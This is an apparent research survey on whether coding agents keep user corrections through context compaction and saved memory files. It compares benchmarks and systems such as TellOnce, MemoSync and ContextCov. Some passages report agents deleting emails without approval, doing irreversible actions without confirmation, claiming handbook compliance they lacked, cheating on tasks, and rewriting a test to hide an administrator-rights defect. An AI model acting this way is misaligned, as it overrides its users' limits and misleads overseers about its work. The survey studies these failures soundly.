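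The label "forgotten requirement" also covers corrections that never worked, since it means that the agent ignored an earlier requirement and never implemented it. A regression is closer to a correction that wears off, and regressions were much rarer. But in the notification example, the agent followed the user's rule in one part of the program and failed to apply it to a part it built later. "Keep it lean" could easily fail this way, since the agent could overbuild each new piece of the export feature. The labels don't show whether compaction, loss of influence or something else caused the forgetting.

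### Earlier and newer results

According to *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models scored 39% lower on average when they received a request in pieces. They made assumptions too early and often failed to recover even after explicit corrections. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that extra training could close most of this gap in small open-weight models, so the gap isn't a fixed limit of language models.

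Newer models don't decline consistently. In the tests by Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5 handled revised details well but a change of task less well. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of SWE-INTERACT. Across 12 models and 61 coding tasks, the average success rate was 40.3% with the full request at the start, 51.6% with requests in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1% under the same three conditions.

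The difference may come from the simulated users. In this benchmark, a program tested the code after each stage and used the results to decide which requirements the user still needed to state. The user in SWE-INTERACT could read the code but not run it, and it sometimes left out requirements. Stages also give an agent more chances to work on the task.

Feng and colleagues also retested some requirements that had passed earlier, and 11.4% of those failed. This rate doesn't measure forgetting alone, because an agent can remember a requirement and still break it by accident. Operators still have reason to recheck an earlier correction after later changes.

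### When the remark is still in the context window

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether rules lose influence even when the context is not compacted. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session that began with them reading a file of eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Between 5 and 25 turns into the session, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against the rules.

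Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the required incident number. Of the four models with results for each rule, three broke prohibitions significantly more often than requirements, while Gemma 4 obeyed nearly all the rules throughout. Failures increased with the amount of text in the context window rather than with the number of turns. An agent that reads several large files could therefore stop following a correction after only a few actions.

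"Keep it lean" is mostly a prohibition, which suggests it may not last. Prohibitions lasted less well than requirements, possibly because a model can copy a required phrase from its previous replies, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. This result may not fully apply here, because the rules came from a file rather than directly from the user, and many of the models were old.

Distance from the instruction can't be the whole explanation either. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) told models to report which stage a task had reached, then checked them at fixed points in scripted conversations. Six of seven models followed the instruction significantly better at the end than earlier. One Qwen3.5 model reported correctly 2.9% of the time after the first completed step and 97.9% of the time when the task was finished. Midway through, models often skipped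 the report or called another tool instead. This suggests that an agent may neglect a standing instruction while it still has work to do, even though it is able to follow it.

#### HANDBOOK.md

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow a long set of standing rules. Each of the 65 tasks places an agent in a fictional company with files, email, chat and other office tools. The agent has to do routine work, such as processing an insurance case, according to a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs check about 13 criteria per task, including whether the agent did anything the handbook forbids.

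The researchers tested 20 models in 30 configurations, with four runs per task. A run passed only if it met every criterion. Claude Fable 5 passed the most runs, at 36.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 23.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 21.9%. Most other models passed fewer than 16%. Many failures were near misses. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 would have passed about 46% of runs if the researchers had allowed one failed criterion.

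The runs were short enough that the harness never had to compact anything. In one task, the handbook required a manager's approval for any item over $5,000, and a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Opus looked up the analyst's account and had all the facts it needed, but it confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the expense. In other failed runs, agents obeyed an email from someone without the necessary authority or skipped a required check. Nearly all of these agents still reported at the end that they had followed the handbook.

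Panavas and colleagues conclude that the handbook's influence "decays with distance". They inferred this from reading failed runs and did not vary the distance, so the agents may instead have struggled with complicated rules. A short remark is much easier to keep track of than a handbook, but it gives the agent no precise rule to check its work against.

### What compaction drops

Summer Yue blamed compaction when an OpenClaw agent deleted her email. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this explanation by asking an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions.

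The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions and lost it in the other 75. The agent disobeyed and made deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). This makes Yue's explanation more plausible, though it can't confirm what happened on her computer.

Wang and colleagues added 15 different instructions to conversations of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived compaction. With one summarizer, adding "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 9.1% to 22.0%. Instructions usually survived more often if they came near the end of the conversation or if the user had repeated them. Most of the summarizers were open-weight models, and many of the conversations were made by joining separate sessions on similar topics, so the survival rate for a current coding agent could be quite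 different.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at real coding sessions. They found 269 user instructions in 44 SWE-chat sessions, 81% of which survived the next compaction. But survival depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

| Instruction | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
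| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent can rediscover what it is building by reading its own files. But after it deletes the configuration system, nothing in those files shows that the operator objected to that system. "Keep it lean" is more like an instruction about how to work than a feature request, so it is probably in one of the higher-risk groups.

The losses also add up over a long session, because each summary builds on the previous one. In a separate test, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary omitted about 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, even though the models were instructed to keep constraints when summarizing. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

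A missing rule doesn't always cause a violation. The agents that cheated in these runs had started before the first compaction, so they didn't start because they had lost the rule. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores, so a lost correction would not show up in the scores.

### How earlier work pulls the agent back

Language models tend to continue existing patterns, as Camassa and Shiller pointed out. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models imitated their own earlier answers and stuck to their reasoning after being corrected. In *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026), search agents that could see their full history often kept selecting links they had already recognized as irrelevant. In the export example, a leftover function that requires settings could have a similar effect.

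According to *GitHarness* (2026), an agent that reuses all its earlier work leaves outdated parts in place, while one that starts over may change parts that were right.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

#### Repeating the correction

Repeating an instruction often helps but doesn't guarantee compliance. In the inbox experiment, restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. Gamage also restored a model's compliance by repeating the rules before the point where it usually broke down. But in the study by Wang, Wang and Wu, reminders did not generally fix the missing progress reports. InterruptBench doesn't show whether repetition alone helps, because each of its repeated messages added new information.

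In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed the agent's work, took notes and decided at each step whether to remind it of something. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9% on command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer service tasks. When the agent was also Opus 4.6, the gains were only about 2.5 percentage points.

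Most of the gain may not come from the notes. In a further comparison on the customer service tasks, Sonnet reached 61.2% with the full system and 60.8% when the second model gave advice without keeping notes. Some of the gain could come from a stronger model advising a weaker one. Sonnet scored slightly lower, 58.6%, when it was shown all the notes at every step, so an operator may do better to repeat the one relevant point than to paste in every earlier instruction.

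#### Pinning it

Pinning means keeping a correction outside the summary so that compaction can't remove it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness added after the summary. The list retained 90–95% of the instructions. In a multiple-choice test of what the model would do next, compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

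This is strong evidence that pinning protects an instruction from compaction, but the test came immediately after the summary, so it doesn't show whether the agent would still follow the instruction 100 actions later. The tested instructions were also clear. If a vague one like "keep it lean" were pinned, the agent would still have the words but not the events that explained them. The operator should therefore pin a fuller version, such as "no configuration system for exports, because the user found it too heavy".

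#### Adding it to the task list or the tests

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that reminds the agent of unfinished items on its to-do list before it can stop. Its developers found, from practical experience rather than a controlled trial, that agents obeyed reminders more often when they arrived as user messages instead of system messages. These reminders suit a correction like "delete the configuration system" better than one like "keep it lean", which the agent can never mark as finished.

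The evidence for tests is better. In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models to make up to 100 rounds of changes to a program. Without test results, even the best combination of model and harness averaged only about six rounds before its first failure. Telling the agent which tests had failed and letting it try again increased the number of successful rounds by up to 12 times. An operator could likewise add a test that fails if the export feature uses more than three packages. The test would keep working after compaction, but it would enforce only that one meaning of "lean".

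#### Starting a fresh session

A fresh session removes the old conversation and some of the influence of earlier work. The evidence for starting one midway through a task is indirect. Agents in SWE-INTERACT did much better when they started with the full specification, but agents in the benchmark by Feng and colleagues did worse that way. Neither study restarted an agent in a half-finished project, where it could still copy the old code.

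The operator also has to know what to put in the new request. After 40 actions and several vague remarks, the full specification may not be written down anywhere. The new agent won't receive the instruction "keep it lean" unless the operator repeats it or has saved it in a memory file.

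## Whether a correction saved to memory changes later work

A week after the export feature, the operator asks for an import feature. The correction "too heavy, keep it lean" can affect the new session only if four steps succeed.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The operator, the agent or the harness stores the correction | The agent apologizes, trims the export feature and saves nothing |
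| Retrieval | The agent or a search program finds the note when it matters | The note mentions only exports, so a search about imports misses it |
| Placement | The note's text goes into the prompt | The harness loads CLAUDE.md, but the note is in AGENTS.md |
| Obedience | The agent's work follows the note | The agent reads "keep it lean" and installs four packages |

If the harness loads the whole memory file at the start, the agent doesn't need to retrieve the correction, but the correction can still be saved in a file that the harness doesn't load. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a version of Claude Code that did not load AGENTS.md by default, so McMillan had to add a line to CLAUDE.md to import it.

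### Writing it down

Memory systems that automatically extract notes from conversations work much better when the user states a preference outright. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, wrote 1,000 preferences into conversations in three ways. For example, a user might say that pollen gives them hay fever, mention sneezing in an email they want polished, or describe behavior that suggests an allergy. The researchers then asked each system about the preference directly.

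Mem0, a memory system that stores short facts from conversations, answered correctly 97.7% of the time when the user had stated the preference, 52.3% when the user had only implied it, and 30.9% when the user had mentioned it in passing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the entire conversation history in its context window, scored 99.3%, 80.4% and 49.0% in the same three cases. So storage can't be the only problem, because models also have trouble recognizing a preference the user hasn't stated directly. A user who says "keep it lean" has stated that preference directly but has at most implied a rule such as "no configuration systems".

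Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested something closer to vague corrections. Across 99 sessions, their simulated users never said how they wanted an assistant to behave and only reacted to what it did. The assistant then had to choose the right behavior, such as whether to ask before acting. With Mem0 and other systems that search for relevant notes, it did no better than with no memory. With a file-based memory, it did better but also applied preferences where they didn't belong. These preferences were about how the assistant communicates and when it asks permission, so the results may differ for preferences about code.

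Saving the remark can also change its meaning. According to *The Memory Trap* (2026), a note can keep a preference but lose the conditions that limited it.

### Notes that the agent never looked up

Another approach is to give the agent tools for saving and searching notes and let it decide when to use them. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, tested this by having Claude Code do one programming task, which was to add an option to Apache Camel, a large open-source Java project. In five runs that began with an empty memory, the agent saved at most one note per run, although the project's instruction files mentioned the memory tools 32 times.

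Saha then put four useful notes in the memory before the agent started, describing where the relevant code was and how it worked. The agent had memory tools and instructions for using them, but it never called them in 114 steps.

In three other runs with the same notes, software inserted them automatically. Two runs used hooks, commands the harness runs at set moments, such as just before the agent edits a file. The third used a program that sat between the harness and the model and added notes to the prompt. In one of the hook runs, the agent received a list of three notes and used its first three tool calls to read them in full. Automatic insertion therefore seems to have also made the agent more likely to use the memory tools.

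| Run | Turns | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes available, not inserted | 114 | $6.23 | 1,297 s |
| Inserted by hooks | 95 | $5.22 | 1,454 s |
| Inserted by hooks | 102 | $6.09 | 1,187 s |
| Inserted between harness and model | 106 | $6.57 | 1,629 s |

These four runs are far too few to show that insertion saves work, and Saha estimates that a reliable figure would need 15 to 20 runs per condition. The experiment had twelve graded runs, and the finding of no memory calls despite useful notes comes from one of them. All twelve runs completed the task, including three with no memory tools, so the agent didn't need the notes to finish it. Saha also developed the memory tool used in the experiment.

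The notes were facts about the code, not corrections. The inserted list had room for only three of the four notes, and the agent recovered the fourth fact by exploring the code, which it could not have done if the missing note had been a preference.

Saha also tested automatic insertion over a very long session, with one run of Claude Haiku 4.5 in each condition. The agent saw ten invented facts once and then audited files while the harness repeatedly compacted the conversation. Without a memory store, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the facts. With a store, the harness reinserted all ten facts after each of 138 compactions.

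But the store protected only what was saved in it. The agent with the store still lost track of the task and at one point reported working on "Phase 52" of a sixteen-phase audit. In both runs, the agent used shell commands, although the instructions for every phase prohibited them. Compaction may have removed the ban partway through a phase, so this doesn't prove that the agent ignored an instruction it could see.

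### Obeying a rule that is in the prompt

McMillan tested whether agents would obey a very simple rule in a CLAUDE.md file, which was to begin every function they wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Without the file, agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. With the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to about 60% to 68% of functions in the main tests.

An agent would never add this comment by chance, so the comment is an unusually clean measure of uptake. The agent still skipped about a third of the functions, even though the rule was impossible to misunderstand, which shows that saving a rule to a memory file does not enforce it. Compliance did not detectably change with the length of the file (25 or 500 lines) or the rule's position in it. The task mattered more, with compliance at 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing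 sidebar. Agents may follow saved rules less well when they edit existing code, but only one of the five tasks involved such edits.

An operator might try to check a saved preference by asking whether the agent remembers it. Seven of the 12 developers interviewed by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) for *MemoSync* did something like this. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the answer is a poor guide to what the agent will do. They tested each preference again with a task where it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic for the person with hay fever. Even the best system acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it had correctly recalled.

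*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also attributes many memory failures to the step after retrieval, when the model has to decide how a note applies to the current task.

### The TellOnce diagnostic

*TellOnce* tested how much each way of supplying a correction helps in coding work. It drew on 32 long transcripts from about two months of one person's work with coding agents. It matched a correction to behavior that violated it in 142 cases, and turned 19 of those cases into new tasks with 29 checks. One check was whether the agent removed its temporary files before finishing.

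They kept only complaints that recurred, merged near-duplicates and removed the preference from each task's prompt. An agent without access to saved rules could therefore satisfy a check only through its ordinary habits. The remaining 123 cases supplied the material for the memories. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
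| Up to five notes retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with a defined scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

Agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks without any rules. Mem0 raised that by about 11 percentage points, all the rules in plain language by 23, and the checked rules by 38.5.

Picking out the relevant rules didn't help. The difference between 54.0% and 55.0% is about two results out of 174 (29 checks for each of six models). But 29 rules are easy to fit in a prompt, and selection could matter more in a memory with hundreds of them.

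Retrieval is only part of the reason for Mem0's lower score. People wrote the 29 rules as instructions, such as "remove temporary or debug files". Mem0 generated its notes automatically, and the published example describes the user as someone who prefers cleanup. An agent could read that note and not treat it as a requirement.

The 70.1% rate reflects two changes. The rules were worded more precisely, stating when they applied and what counted as following them, and a checker used those criteria to inspect the agent's work. The diagnostic had no condition with the precise wording but no checker, so the 16-point gain over the relevant rules alone could come from either change. All the preferences came from one person, so another operator's rates could be quite different.

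### How a remark becomes a rule

TellOnce is also a working system that adds this kind of checking to existing agents. After each user message, it goes through the following steps:

1. A language model decides whether the message might contain a lasting correction. If unsure, it assumes that it might.
2. The model reads the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to. It lists what the user rejects, what is still acceptable and what should change in future, and supports this with exact quotes from the user.
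3. It compares the correction with the saved rules, then adds a rule, revises one or saves nothing. Each rule records the required behavior, where it applies, and any conditions and exceptions.
4. If possible, it creates a check. A simple program can enforce a word limit, for example, while rules that call for judgment go to a language model with written criteria.
5. It tests the check on three to nine invented cases, including some that follow the rule, some that break it and at least one to which it doesn't apply. The check becomes active only if a separate model call agrees with the expected answers and the check gets every case right.

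In later tasks, the system shows the agent the relevant rules and can run checks before an action, after a file changes or before the final reply. It can block an action or prompt the agent to revise its work, up to three times per user message in the main tests.

For example, a user might say, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." If an agent later keeps the workaround but deletes the explanation, the check fails, and the system can ask the agent to restore the explanation. A reworded comment with the same explanation would pass. The rule doesn't apply to other projects.

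#### Why "keep it lean" would probably stay inactive

If TellOnce can't determine what behavior the user wants or where it should apply, it doesn't create a lasting rule. If a saved rule turns out to be ambiguous, TellOnce leaves it inactive, neither showing it to the agent nor checking it. This caution makes sense because a misunderstanding in a saved rule can affect every later task. A rule that is clear but hard to check still goes to the agent as guidance.

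"Too heavy, keep it lean" would probably pass the first step. But even with the recent conversation as context, it doesn't specify the behavior to change or the scope of the rule. By its own rules, TellOnce should save nothing or leave the rule inactive. The agent would then start the import feature as if the operator had never complained. None of the steps above includes asking the operator for the missing details.

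The operator could instead write, "In this project, don't build configuration systems for import or export features unless I ask for adjustable settings." This instruction specifies a behavior, a scope and an exception. A check could compare the request with the changed files. The agent would fail if it added a settings file nobody had asked for and pass if it wrote one function with a fixed format. The check would not apply if the agent only edited documentation.

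*TellOnce* tested its handling of unclear instructions with 24 examples that described a behavior but not when it should apply. It correctly held back all 24, rejected all 48 instructions meant for a single task, and accepted 113 of the 120 that should have become lasting rules. With Claude Haiku 4.5 making the decisions, it held back only 18 of the 24 unclear examples. An instruction like "Keep it lean" also leaves the behavior itself unclear, so the test doesn't measure how reliably the system would recognize that kind of vagueness.

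A clear rule may still be impossible to check automatically. In another test with 31 well-specified rules, the system had too little evidence to judge 19 of them and correctly declined to write checks for those. It wrote checks that passed all their test cases for only eight of the other 12.

### Later tasks without further corrections

To see whether saved corrections carry over, the researchers used simulated users to correct agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze the agents' memories and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. ClawArena involves answering questions and working with files as new information arrives, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. The table gives the percentage of responses that broke at least one of the user's preferences.

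| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

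TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as they did with the other methods. PGMem, which organizes memories as a graph, had the second fewest in every row. On ClawArena, more than a third of responses still had violations with TellOnce. A response counts as a violation if it breaks even one preference, so these rates aren't comparable with the rates for individual checks in the diagnostic.

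The researchers also gave agents the same saved rules as text, without the checks, which partly separates the effect of the wording from the effect of enforcement. On ClawArena, adding the checks reduced violations by another 15 to 16 percentage points for each model. On MemoryArena, it reduced them by only 0.7 to 2.7 points, because the agents already followed most of the written rules.

The written rules also helped on their own. GPT-5.6 Luna broke a preference in 49.8% of ClawArena responses when it had the relevant rules as text, compared with 73.6% with PGMem. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three simulated users and results varied considerably between them.

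A separate test used coding tasks from the SWE-Together benchmark, with feedback about errors and missing requirements rather than personal preferences. After learning from 60 tasks, TellOnce raised the average first-attempt score on 49 new tasks from 36.4 to 38.2 with Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with Sol. These small gains suggest that saved corrections are more effective at getting an agent to follow a known preference than at improving its coding.

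### Turning an instruction file into checks

Many operators already keep their corrections in a file such as AGENTS.md. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that turns such a file into automatic checks. If a rule in the file forbids a command, the system intercepts the command and tells the agent which rule it broke. Other checks look for banned code patterns or files in the wrong place. A language model can check rules about design, but it only issues warnings.

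Sharma tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks in 12 projects, using instruction files generated from each project's existing documentation and settings. With only the file in the prompt, 67.0% of the agent's final changes had no violations. With the checks, this rose to 88.3%. The agent also fixed slightly more bugs with the checks, 57.3% compared with 53.0%.

The 88.3% is probably too high, because the study graded the agent's work with the same checks that had guided the agent. People reviewed a sample of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and judged about 83% of those flags correct. The study also had no condition without the instruction file, so we can't tell how much of the 67.0% was due to the file.

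A third condition used a language model as a critic in place of the checks. Sharma reports that only 50.3% of the final changes in this condition were free of violations, which would mean the critic made compliance worse. But the published table gives the same result, 151 clean changes out of 300, for both the automatic checks and the critic's verdict. The two results differed widely for the other agents, so someone may have entered the critic's verdict in the wrong column. The 50.3% is therefore weak evidence against using a language model as a reviewer.

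ContextCov applies the strictest reading of an ambiguous instruction, the opposite of what TellOnce does. Given "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing packages), it blocks three competing tools throughout the project. Sharma argues that developers can relax a rule that is too strict, whereas violations that nobody notices build up.

That approach works better for "Use pnpm" than for "keep it lean". The strictest reading of "keep it lean" might ban all new packages, which could make the code longer. Sharma's study excludes instructions that are too vague to enforce. The generated checks would still help with such instructions, because the operator can read most of them and see how the system interpreted the rule. If "keep it lean" has become a limit on packages when the operator meant settings, the operator can spot the mistake before the agent starts work.

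### Whether a memory shaped the result

Operators often can't tell what a saved correction did. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, and 11 said they could not tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory.

Their system, MemoSync, shows which memories it plans to give the agent and lets the developer change the selection. While the agent works, it cites the memories it is using. Afterwards, a separate copy of the conversation reviews the work and gives each memory one of four labels:

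- *violated*, if the agent did not follow it
- *shaped*, if it changed what the agent did
- *not applicable*, if nothing in the task called for it
- *no visible effect*

In the researchers' example, a project rule says to store prices as whole cents. The agent writes 12.5 for an order of $12.50, so the audit labels the rule "violated" and points to the line. The developer can then make the rule mandatory for the next turn. For the import feature, an audit could show that the agent received the note "no configuration systems" and built one anyway. That would rule out a retrieval failure and spare the operator from rewriting the note.

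In one study, 132 people used an agent to build parts of two web applications. Some had MemoSync, and others had automatic memory or a shared text file. After each session, they rated on a five-point scale how fully the agent had applied each memory, and a language model rated the same thing from the finished code. The two ratings differed by an average of 0.19 points with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the text file. MemoSync's audit and citations probably helped people see what the agent had done, though even without them the average difference was less than half a point.

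The same study seems to contradict the TellOnce diagnostic. In all three groups, the finished code reflected about 90% or more of what participants wanted the agent to remember. This may be because memories can include facts about the project, such as a port number, that the code would match anyway. Participants also reviewed the memories after each session, so some memories could have described work that was already finished. The study had no comparison runs without the memories, so the high match rate doesn't show that the memories caused it.

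The "shaped" label has the same limitation, because the audit sees only one version of the task.

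## When saved corrections are out of date or applied too widely

A saved correction can also change work that the operator never meant it to affect. Suppose the export agent saved the note "user wants lean code". Months later, someone asks the agent for a payment form, and it leaves out the card number checks to keep the form short. The note can also go out of date, such as when the company starts offering customers a choice of file formats and the agent keeps building exports with only one. A vague remark makes both errors more likely because the operator never said where it applied or for how long, so whoever writes the note has to guess.

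### How a passing remark becomes a standing rule

*The Memory Trap* tested whether notes from harmless sessions lead agents to take risks later. In each session, an agent did one of 20 small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and, as instructed, saved a note about the user.

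The researchers then gave the note to the same model in a fresh session with a much riskier task. In each of the 200 tasks, the agent could find a reason to check with the user before acting. For comparison, the model also did the tasks with no memory and, separately, with a transcript of the chore instead of the note. The table shows how often five Claude models acted without asking on the 100 coding tasks.

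| Model | No memory | Transcript | Saved note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 33.2% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% |

The other 100 were everyday tasks, such as canceling a home care visit. The results were similar, even though all the notes came from coding chores.

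In one session, a user asked Opus 4.7 to delete a file the user had added that morning and told it, "You don't need to run it by me, just do it." The agent recorded that the user preferred action over confirmation "even for irreversible actions", which the user had not said. In the later task, a user asked the agent to remove a step from a storage setup because it failed half the time and kept alerting the engineer on call. That step restored access limits after an earlier step opened all the storage to every reader.

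In ten runs without the note, Opus 4.7 never removed the step without checking first. In all ten runs with the note, it removed the step as its first action, which exposed confidential case files in the simulation. This task was one of the worst. Across all the coding runs, Opus 4.7 acted without asking only about half the time.

Part of the problem is how agents write notes: a model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But narrower notes were not much safer. Those the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest ones.

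The closest match to "keep it lean" is a variant where the user asked for a chore and added "you should prioritize speed here". The word "here" limits the remark to that chore, but only 32 of 575 notes included the limit. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in 57% of the coding tasks. In a separate set of coding tasks, it skipped an optional safety check 72% of the time. "Keep it lean" also states a priority, but has no word like "here" to limit it to one task.

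A complaint about quality can also be applied too widely. Some users in the study said that overly soft feedback had let them down, and they asked for stricter criticism. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

The researchers designed every later task so that the note did not apply to it, so these rates don't show how often notes cause trouble in ordinary use. A note about lean code would probably do less damage than one about skipping confirmation. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes a more mundane case, in which an assistant saved a note on how to run a health check and later exposed login credentials by following it.

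### What reduced the harm

*The Memory Trap* did not test any remedies, but it found that transcripts usually did less harm than notes, perhaps because they preserve the original situation. But on tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, transcripts did about as much harm as notes for three of the five models.

Newer Claude models asked for confirmation more reliably, but they weren't safer in every test. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated tests for correct code, then were given correct tests that had caught a real defect. After ten repairs, Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 82.3% of runs when it had its notes and 3.2% when it had no memory. In one case, the defect gave unknown users administrator rights, and agents rewrote the test to expect this.

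GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models. Only 15% of its notes about skipping confirmation stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. Even so, its notes about speed raised its rate of unsafe actions from 18% to 30% on one half of the 200 tasks and from 15% to 31% on the other.

### When the instruction file and the code disagree

A correction that was right when the operator saved it can become wrong as the project changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI instruction files had never changed after the first commit.

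Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code followed different conventions. In one, the instructions were to report messages with `print`, but all the code used a logging library. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature that required four or five choices of this kind. Each convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so an agent's tendency to use one convention could not explain the result.

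The agents' choices matched the outdated file 90.1% of the time and the existing code 4.2% of the time. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 of the 80, it changed working code to fit the file, and after 17 of these rewrites the project's original tests no longer passed. A saved correction like "keep it lean" could likewise lead an agent to strip down features nobody had asked it to touch.

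An earlier paper, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), found that agents followed a written standard over contradictory code in all 39 trials, even when the standard called for worse code. Agents chose the better of two forms 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with an outdated one. The outdated standard stopped agents from learning even the little they could from the code alone.

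Outdated memories can also be worse than no memory in tasks other than coding. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test in which an agent that kept every old entry scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Having the newest entry override older ones did not raise the score.

#### How the file reaches the model

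Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in a user message directly after the system prompt, with a preamble stating that the model "MUST follow" the file's instructions "exactly as written". Codex puts AGENTS.md in the same kind of message and labels it as instructions, but includes no such requirement. Both tools put the operator's personal file before the project's file. The model sees existing code only as tool output, after the agent opens a file.

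Xu and Wu think they got this result because models learn to rank instructions above tool output. That is plausible, and it fits the fact that Claude Code noticed the conflict and still followed the file. But they did not test it by delivering the same text in a different way. An agent might also follow the file because a written rule is more explicit than a pattern in the code.

An operator may not notice when the harness starts loading a different file. Since September 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md if a project has no CLAUDE.md, according to *Claude Code Memory*, a practitioner's guide. An outdated AGENTS.md that Claude Code used to ignore may now affect its work.

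### A one-sentence fix and when it misleads

Xu and Wu also ran every project with one extra sentence in the operator's personal instruction file. In it, they told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it conflicts with the documentation, and to list the conflicts in its final reply.

| Agent | Extra sentence | Choices that matched the code | Runs that reported a conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code |
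|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 |
| Codex | No | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 |
| Codex | Yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 |

The share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. This is a large effect for one sentence, and the operator doesn't have to find the outdated line first.

However, Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file, not the code, was out of date. The extra sentence would mislead an agent whenever the file is right and the code is wrong. In some trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, the written standard said to store money as whole cents, but the existing code divided it into fractions. An agent given the extra sentence would probably copy the faulty code.

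Saved corrections are especially prone to this problem, because an operator usually saves one after disliking something the agent has built. Suppose the project still contains three features with elaborate settings when the operator saves "no configuration systems". The existing code contradicts the correction, and an agent that follows the code over the correction will build a fourth. The extra sentence suits rules that describe how the code already looks, such as "we use `print` for messages". For a rule meant to change the code, the operator needs to add that it applies to new work even where older code differs, though nobody has tested that addition.

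### Why agents obey some files and ignore others

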